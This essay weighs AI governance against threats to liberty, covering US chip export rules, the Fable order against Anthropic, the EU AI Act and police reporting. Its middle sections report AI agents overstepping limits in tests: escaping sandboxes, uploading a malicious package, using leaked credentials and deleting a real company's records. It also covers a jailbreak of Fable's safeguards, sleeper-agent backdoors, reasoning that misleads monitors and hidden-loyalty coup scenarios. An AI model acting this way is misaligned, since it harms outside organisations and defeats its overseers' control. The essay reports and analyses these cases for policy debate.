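The Trump administration soon wrote detailed rules of its own, this time for reasons of trade and rivalry with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, will now consider applications to sell chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for checking customers' identities, and list remote users in China, Russia and several other countries. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. A buyer that rents out computing power needs the bureau's agreement to pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the licence does not name. The bureau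 may check much of this "using any methods it deems appropriate".

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander notes that he has heard no complaint about these rules from the people who call Plan A a dystopia. He has found an inconsistency, but he makes the rules sound broader than they are. They apply only to exports to two places, and they relaxed an earlier policy of refusing such sales by default. They don't affect an American company that buys the same chips for a data centre in Texas. A Chinese company that dislikes the terms can buy from Huawei, whereas Plan A would leave it no unregulated supplier.

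The price of the licences should bother libertarians more than the identity checks do, because it turned a national security control into a source of revenue. According to JD Supra, Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow the sales in exchange for a 25% fee for the US government.

Officials also drafted a much broader rule, according to press reports described in Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). It would have required licences for AI chip exports to any country, with conditions that depended on the quantity. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have faced the lightest checks, and buyers of more would have needed approval in advance. For more than 200,000 chips, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances, and the recipient would have had to invest in American AI. Saif Khan, a former Biden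 official, worried that the administration wanted leverage over its allies. The administration withdrew the draft on 13 March.

A Chinese university has its own reasons to dislike American export controls, but the reported terms still matter because they would have given Washington a veto over most of the world's frontier data centres. Washington would have gained this power without a treaty, a world government or any concern about extinction, simply because American companies design the best chips. A bad market reaction and disagreement among officials were enough to stop the plan this time.

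### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused to loosen contract terms barring their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American company. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the move legally dubious. Anthropic was still fighting it in court in June.

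A government, like any customer, may refuse a contract it dislikes. The label goes further, because it can keep a company's products out of other contractors' military work. In this case the protection against surveillance was a private company's terms of use, and the government used its buying power against the company for keeping them. This is hard to reconcile with Thiel's story, in which people who worry about AI safety bring surveillance closer. Terms of use are a fragile protection, though, since a rival can offer looser ones.

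### Eighteen days without Fable

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that asked developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' early access to models with strong hacking abilities. R Street reports that Trump had dropped a planned 90-day review after industry leaders objected.

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos went to a small group of trusted security partners. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that no foreign person could use either model without a licence, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable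 way to check users' nationality, so it shut off access to both models for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the method gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more powerful model. David Sacks said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replied that several weaker models, including one of OpenAI's, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code.

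Anthropic had strong reasons to play down the problem. It had filed confidentially to go public that month, and Fortune (2026) reports that a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion. But if its tests were sound, the order did little to improve security, because attackers could get the same help from models that remained on sale.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company, privately and without public consultation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he cited a regulation about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. It also questions whether using a model counts as exporting it, since the user receives an answer, not the weights. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible on its face, but notes that the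 House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access because existing controls had not traditionally covered it. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the government lifted it a week later.

Anthropic had by then added a filter that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, computing power for official research, and its reports on misuse before publication. These are the company's own descriptions of its commitments, and no published rule requires competitors to match them.

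Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a congressional hearing in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). When a legislator asked how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal". That answer could make developers reluctant to decline the voluntary framework.

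The R Street Institute argues that Lutnick imposed the licensing system that Trump's June order disclaimed. But Trump stated only that the order's section on frontier models did not authorise compulsory licensing. He did not forbid it, and another section preserved every department's existing powers. Libertarians who want to keep the state out of AI releases would need a law that also bars departments from using those powers to control them.

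### A voluntary accord and a binding law

On 29 September 2026 Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

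The accord currently offers little support for the capture argument, because only these large companies bear its cost and startups may ignore it. That could change if the companies help write the standards and Congress later makes them mandatory for everyone.

The European Union's AI safety law, the AI Act, has allowed the European Commission since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Commission lacks the power to act because the law exempts research.

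The EU's AI Act contrasts with the Fable order. Companies could read the Act's rules years before enforcement began, lawyers can argue about an exemption written into the law, and a company can appeal against a fine to the EU's Court of Justice. The Act also restrains governments in some respects. For example, it bans social scoring, in which an authority rates people's behaviour and uses the ratings to treat them worse in unrelated matters. But it exempts military and national security uses, where many libertarians would most want limits.

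The Act does support the capture argument in one respect, because its maximum fine can take a larger share of turnover from a small company than from a large one. The maximum is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it exceeds 3% for any company with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of it. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, but that might not reassure investors in small companies.

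China's rules come closer to what Marc Andreessen fears. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values", and those whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. This gives regulators a chance to examine a model's politics. But the Chinese government already censored newspapers and websites, and it did not need the argument that AI could cause human extinction to start censoring chatbots too.

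### Who reads the conversations

In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier over posts that described gun violence. According to an account Alexander quotes, about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, and the company's leaders decided the posts did not show a credible or imminent plan. After the shooting, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa to discuss when they should report harmful conversations to the police.

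The minister's reaction is easy to understand, but a lower threshold for reports would expose a great many innocent people. Suppose that a billion people use chatbots and 100 of them are planning a killing. A filter catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 of the others. The police then receive about 10,090 names, of which

90 / 10,090 ≈ 0.9%

belong to real planners. Human reviewers could remove many of the false alarms, but only by reading those people's conversations.

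A company reads messages on its own servers, decides what is dangerous and may volunteer what it finds to the police, who then need no warrant. No treaty or AI safety statute created this system. Alexander argues that only Plan A, with its zero data retention rule, would end the practice. He overstates this, since a legislature could pass a privacy law without regulating chips.

Some of the monitoring does stem from fear of dangerous AI. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company requires Fable customers' data to be kept for 30 days so that it can find and stop attempts to get around the safeguards. The company chose this policy without state involvement, but it shows that safety measures can erode privacy.

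### Which powers governments used

| Measure | Legal basis | Did an AI safety law make it possible? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting order, 2023 | Defense Production Act, cyber emergency of 2015 | No, an order with safety aims used older laws | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Chip rule, January 2026 | Export control law | No | In force for China and Macau |
| Action against Anthropic, February 2026 | Government purchasing powers | No | Anthropic was contesting it in June |
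| Fable order, June 2026 | Export control law | No | Lifted after 18 days |
| EU powers, August 2026 | AI Act | Yes | Investigations reported to be close |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary agreement | No | Auditors due by 31 December |
| Reports of users to police | Company policy, political pressure | No | Continuing |

Critics can read this record as proof that a state will take control of AI as soon as it has a reason, and that warnings about danger provide one. Anthropic described Mythos as better at hacking than nearly all human experts, and days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block unacceptable models. The R Street Institute applies the ratchet argument to this letter, warning that the Fable order is now a standing tool that any later administration can use against a company it finds inconvenient. Kessler's testimony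 strongly supports that argument.

Safety advocates can answer that the government took control through its trade, security and purchasing powers, which carry fewer checks than a good statute would. Amodei had also asked for protection against political favouritism. Anthropic called for a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts in its statement on the order, and Rozenshtein thinks Congress must set the standards. On this view, blocking safety laws only led to the improvised licensing that Dean Ball complained about.

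The legal record supports the view of those advocating a new statute about what made these acts possible, since every forceful American measure rested on a law that had nothing to do with AI safety. But a new statute would not by itself remove the old powers. An official who found its hearings too slow could still send a letter under export law. To prevent this, Congress would have to make the new process the only way to stop a release, except perhaps in a brief emergency that a court could review. A permanent licensing system could also keep more models off the market than an occasional letter does, even if it treated every company fairly. Libertarians therefore have to choose between occasional arbitrary orders and a permanent, orderly system, and there have been too few cases so far to tell which restricts people more.

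### Why a global regime remains untested

Every government discussed here had rivals, and that restrained some of them. Rozenshtein observed that a long ban on Fable could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry, which gave Washington a reason to settle quickly. Foreign customers who lost access could switch to other companies' models, and the R Street Institute expects the episode to encourage countries to build their own. A worldwide authority would face much less of this pressure. It would have to be restrained by its own rules and by disagreements among its members, such as through the American and Chinese vetoes in the draft treaty, and nobody has tried those checks with AI.

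The period since 2023 is also very short. Even if a power over AI had a 10% chance each year of turning into lasting political control, there would be a 73% chance that it would not happen within three years (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). Reporting rules for banks took decades to grow to their present size.

These governments acted on chip sales, finished models, contracts and users. None of the measures stopped a training run, so they don't show what inspectors would demand, or how companies and other countries would resist, if governments tried to enforce a pause.

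## The dangers of AI itself, to life and to liberty

Whether governance is the greater threat also depends on what AI would do without it. AI could escape its developers' control. It could also help a small group control everyone else, which is what libertarians fear from governance. Most evidence about loss of control came from artificial experiments until the summer of 2026, when several companies reported that their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

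### Break-ins during tests

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had been communicating and collaborating beforehand. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

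Anthropic added a fourth case on 9 September, with a long assessment. It had by then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases the model was doing a hacking exercise built by the same outside partner, in which it had to find hidden text on a fictional target's machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models also ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests.

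The case that worried the company most involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. It needed an email address to register and a phone number to get the address, so it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. When that failed, it found a free, disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

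Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts after concluding that it was working in a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it recognised the mistake, but this may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the episode from various points.

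In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models were misaligned, because they had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. Researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, but the model still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the earlier work were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model's written reasoning would also have misled one of Anthropic's new monitors, although monitors that block actions as they happen would have caught it.

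The assessment found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between copies of Claude and no goal beyond the exercise. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But a configuration error cannot explain all of this behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which had deliberately given it internet access.

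### Why the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that known misalignment would do little harm, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would very likely have been noticed. A security specialist's blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the company raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

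METR, a research group that tests advanced models, published an outside review in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review but made no redactions.

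This reassurance won't last long, because AI companies spend most of their effort on removing those limits. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. If models are safe mainly because they can't do much, each new one weakens the case for safety unless alignment and monitoring improve at the same pace.

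### From break-ins to extinction

None of this shows that AI will kill everyone. A rogue system could do so only if it acted against people's wishes, survived their attempts to shut it down and acquired the means to kill billions. The break-ins are good evidence that models will act against their developers' wishes, but very little evidence about the other two conditions. They also weaken Marc Andreessen's argument that AI is no threat because it isn't alive and has no goals, since Mythos 5 attacked strangers' computers while pursuing only the exercise that people had set for it.

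How much the incidents should change someone's estimate of extinction depends heavily on the estimate they started with. In an exercise that predates the incidents, 22 forecasters and specialists with opposing views worked on the question together. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Suppose, for illustration, that incidents like these are three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. The odds then triple for both groups. The worried estimate goes from odds of 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of

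0.75 / 1.75 ≈ 43%,

while the sceptical estimate rises only to about 0.36%. A sceptic can therefore accept everything in Anthropic's assessment and still consider extinction very unlikely. The incidents make a much stronger case for compulsory incident reports and outside audits, since Anthropic's own testing before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

### How a few people could take power

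Tyrants have always depended on helpers who can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev. The KGB's special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, that advanced AI could let a leader seize power without human helpers, even in an established democracy, most directly by replacing them. A head of government could buy AI systems to do the work of officials, analysts and soldiers, and justify each purchase by its cost or by a rival country's progress. But if the systems obey the leader rather than the law, each purchase removes somebody who could have refused an illegal order. Once these systems do most of the army's and police's work, the leader can cancel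 an election without persuading anyone to go along.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a coup needs 20 commanders and that each would obey with a probability of 90%. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

If 20 copies of one model replace them and all behave identically, the chance is 90%. The uniformity could also protect liberty, because a model reliably trained to refuse would refuse in every post. The effect on liberty therefore depends heavily on who chooses the model's loyalties and whether anyone else can check them.

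An executive or engineer at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve one person while behaving normally in tests. The company would sell the model widely, perhaps to the army, and use it to help build later models, which could inherit the hidden loyalty. Evan Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated a simple form of hidden behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Using a model to stage a coup would require a far more elaborate deception, which nobody has demonstrated. Anthropic's risk report considers deliberately engineered misalignment separately and rates that risk as low too.

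A small group could also keep the best AI for itself. If its models became superhuman at hacking, weapons design and political strategy before anyone else's, the group could use millions of copies to seek power while courts, newspapers and rival agencies relied on weaker systems. A lead of a few months might be enough if the AI also sped up AI research, because the lead would then grow.

These scenarios assume AI far beyond anything available in 2026, and armies are usually slow to replace soldiers. The plotters would also be in danger. One reader of the report argued that people who seize power with AI have to trust it and cannot easily use other people to keep it in check, so a misaligned system could take the power from them. Someone who expects AI to be about as important as the internet has little reason to fear either a coup or extinction. But a person who thinks AI is too weak to endanger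 humanity cannot also argue that regulators would be dangerous with it because it is so powerful.

Davidson and his co-authors propose safeguards that don't require anyone to monitor private computers. They want developers to audit their models for hidden loyalties, forbid those models to help with coups, and give several institutions access to the most capable ones. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier and publish rules for how they use it.

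### Cameras and protest in China

Coups by AI are still hypothetical, but local governments in China have used AI against unrest for years. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether facial recognition helps these governments prevent protest, and whether government spending helps the firms that make it. They collected data on 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020, and on almost three million government contracts. They matched the contracts with a list of 7,837 facial-recognition firms and identified about 28,000 public-security contracts. One police contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

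Local governments bought more facial recognition software and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after an episode of unrest. Police agencies that acquired more of the software later hired fewer officers and put a larger share of recruits into desk jobs. This is a small, early example of machines replacing people a ruler would otherwise need.

It is harder to tell whether the technology works, because officials buy it for places where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues got around this problem by using records of the weather, which officials cannot control and which affects how likely people are to protest. The same weather conditions produced less unrest in places that had already bought more public-security AI. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no such difference, so the result probably does not just reflect local wealth or enthusiasm for technology.

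The firms also gained. Two years after its first security contract from a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, many of them for commercial customers. Its chance of starting to export had tripled. In this case technological growth and repression reinforced each other, whereas Peter Thiel expects such growth to protect people from tyranny.

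Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for the Chinese government's stability. They measured local unrest, not revolts that could bring down a regime, and they relied on news reports in a country that censors news, though their counts were close to Radio Free Asia's. Still, the study measures an effect that has already occurred, and no one has evidence that strong for tyranny through AI regulation. Officials did not need a treaty or a fear of extinction to build the system.

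### Would a slowdown spread power?

The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, thinks an unregulated race would probably end in either AI takeover or dictatorship, the two endings of its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander explains how the dictatorship could come about. One company wins the race, perhaps as peacefully as Google won internet search. Because its AI can do most jobs, the company collects the income that now goes to workers and uses it to buy more and more of the economy. Once its government gets involved, the two may gradually merge, the government may seize the company, or the company may overthrow the government, and ordinary people have little influence over any of this.

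The planners want a rising ceiling on AI capabilities to prevent such a victory. They expect 10 to 15 companies in three to five countries to have roughly equal AI, instead of a race among about three big laboratories in each of one or two countries. They predict that in 2035 about ten companies would have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leader. The slower pace would also give legislatures time to write rules that preserve their own power, and voters time to demand a share of the wealth.

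The case is plausible but depends on the race having a winner. Half a dozen close competitors might stay close, as carmakers have, unless AI research speeds up so much that a small lead becomes decisive. The predictions about 2035 also assume that governments follow the plan. Two governments would hold switches that could halt everyone's chips, and they might decide to allow fewer than ten companies. Alexander shares some of this doubt but argues that critics who reject the plan should offer another way to stop a few companies from gaining an outsized share of power.

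### Wide access and competition

Libertarians usually propose wide access to AI instead, through open-weight models and competing companies, so that no ruler can switch it all off and no company can set the terms for everyone. Jeremy Howard also favours this approach. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, makes a related case without the libertarian premises in his July 2026 essay *All Watched Over*.

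The title comes from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan that inspired Californian computer hobbyists. Many people on the left then hated computers as tools of large companies and the military, but the hobbyists thought small, cheap machines could liberate people, and their movement led to the personal computer. Barak would like AI to follow a similar path but admits it is going the other way, since greater intelligence has so far required ever more chips, data and electricity. He worries that power could by default end up with a few companies or with AI itself.

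Barak accepts that the risks are real, but he doesn't accept that safety requires a government, a careful company or a well-meaning AI to be in charge. He points out that there were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy era and that the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there, but he thinks in hindsight that the loss of freedom was not worth it. He would invest in safeguards while measuring both the risks and how well the safeguards work. He thinks trying to achieve perfect safety would fail and take away people's liberty. He also doubts that centralised means can lead to a decentralised future, which directly challenges Plan A.

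His historical examples are inconclusive, because neither spies nor terrorists could have killed everyone, and Americans later had the chance to correct their government's excesses. He argues more persuasively against seeking perfect safety than against safety rules in general. He also relies on people, institutions and legislators to keep AI's power widely distributed, but doesn't explain how they would do so. Laws against monopoly, or a duty to share research, would also be AI governance.

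The cost of training is a serious obstacle to any plan for wide access. According to Alexander, the latest open-weight models cost more than $100 million each to train, and he doubts that companies would give away one that cost $10 billion in 2030. Most of the best ones come from a few Chinese companies, so wide access now depends on their generosity and on the Chinese government's permission. Falling costs help, but with a delay. If training efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, matching a $10 billion model two years later would cost about

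$10 billion / 6² ≈ $280 million.

Many more organisations could afford that, but two years is a long time if the leader is using its model to build better ones.

Access to a model is also different from access to the hardware that runs it. Suppose a government has a million chips, a group of dissidents has a thousand, and each chip runs ten copies of the same open-weight model. The government then has ten million AI workers and the dissidents have ten thousand. The dissidents could still use theirs to check official claims and secure their own computers, but they could not match the government's effort. Rival companies with large data centres would be a stronger check on the government.

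Misuse also tests the libertarian argument. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including attempts at fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had also blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. The company could stop these users because it ran the models and could see how people used them, which is the kind of monitoring that libertarians dislike. Nobody can cut off a user who runs an open-weight model at home, and the surveillance cases show that such a user may threaten other people's liberty.

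In July Alexander expected open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within six to twelve months if trends continued. Anyone could then remove the open models' safeguards, and Mythos 5 was running without its cyber safeguards when it broke into strangers' systems. Defenders would have the same models, and they might well keep up in software by fixing flaws before attackers found them. They would have a much harder time with a new pathogen, because people can't be protected overnight. The libertarian case for openness is therefore fairly strong for most uses of AI but weak for models that could substantially help someone start a pandemic.

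### Tyranny on both sides of the comparison

If AI can produce tyranny by itself, leaving it alone risks liberty as well as lives. In the break-even calculation, a control that prevents some of this tyranny could add more tyranny risk of its own and still be worthwhile. But a badly designed control could make the danger from AI worse, for example by leaving one approved project with no competitors.

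| How AI could produce tyranny | What wide access would do | What supervised limits would do |
|---|---|---|
| A leader replaces officials and soldiers with obedient AI | Little, because the state still has the weapons | Help only if they bind the army and police |
| A developer hides a loyalty in a model | Let outsiders examine published models, though they may miss the trigger | Help if independent auditors can see how developers train models |
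| A small group keeps the best AI for itself | Help a great deal while open models stay near the frontier | Help if many companies can reach the ceiling, harm if only one project remains |
| A government watches its citizens with AI | Give citizens better tools, but also let more people spy | Nothing, unless the law also limits government use |

David Sacks's fear of "1984" belongs mostly in the last row, and neither approach deals with it well without laws about what governments may do with AI.

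Opponents of governance who call it the greater threat must show that the tyranny it would add is worse than the extinction and tyranny it would prevent. That is much harder than comparing it with extinction alone, and it gets harder the more powerful they expect AI to be. Their case is strongest against controls that exempt the state. A rule that restrained private developers but let armies and intelligence agencies build what they liked would not stop a leader from assembling an obedient machine workforce, and it would weaken the companies best able to build a rival one.
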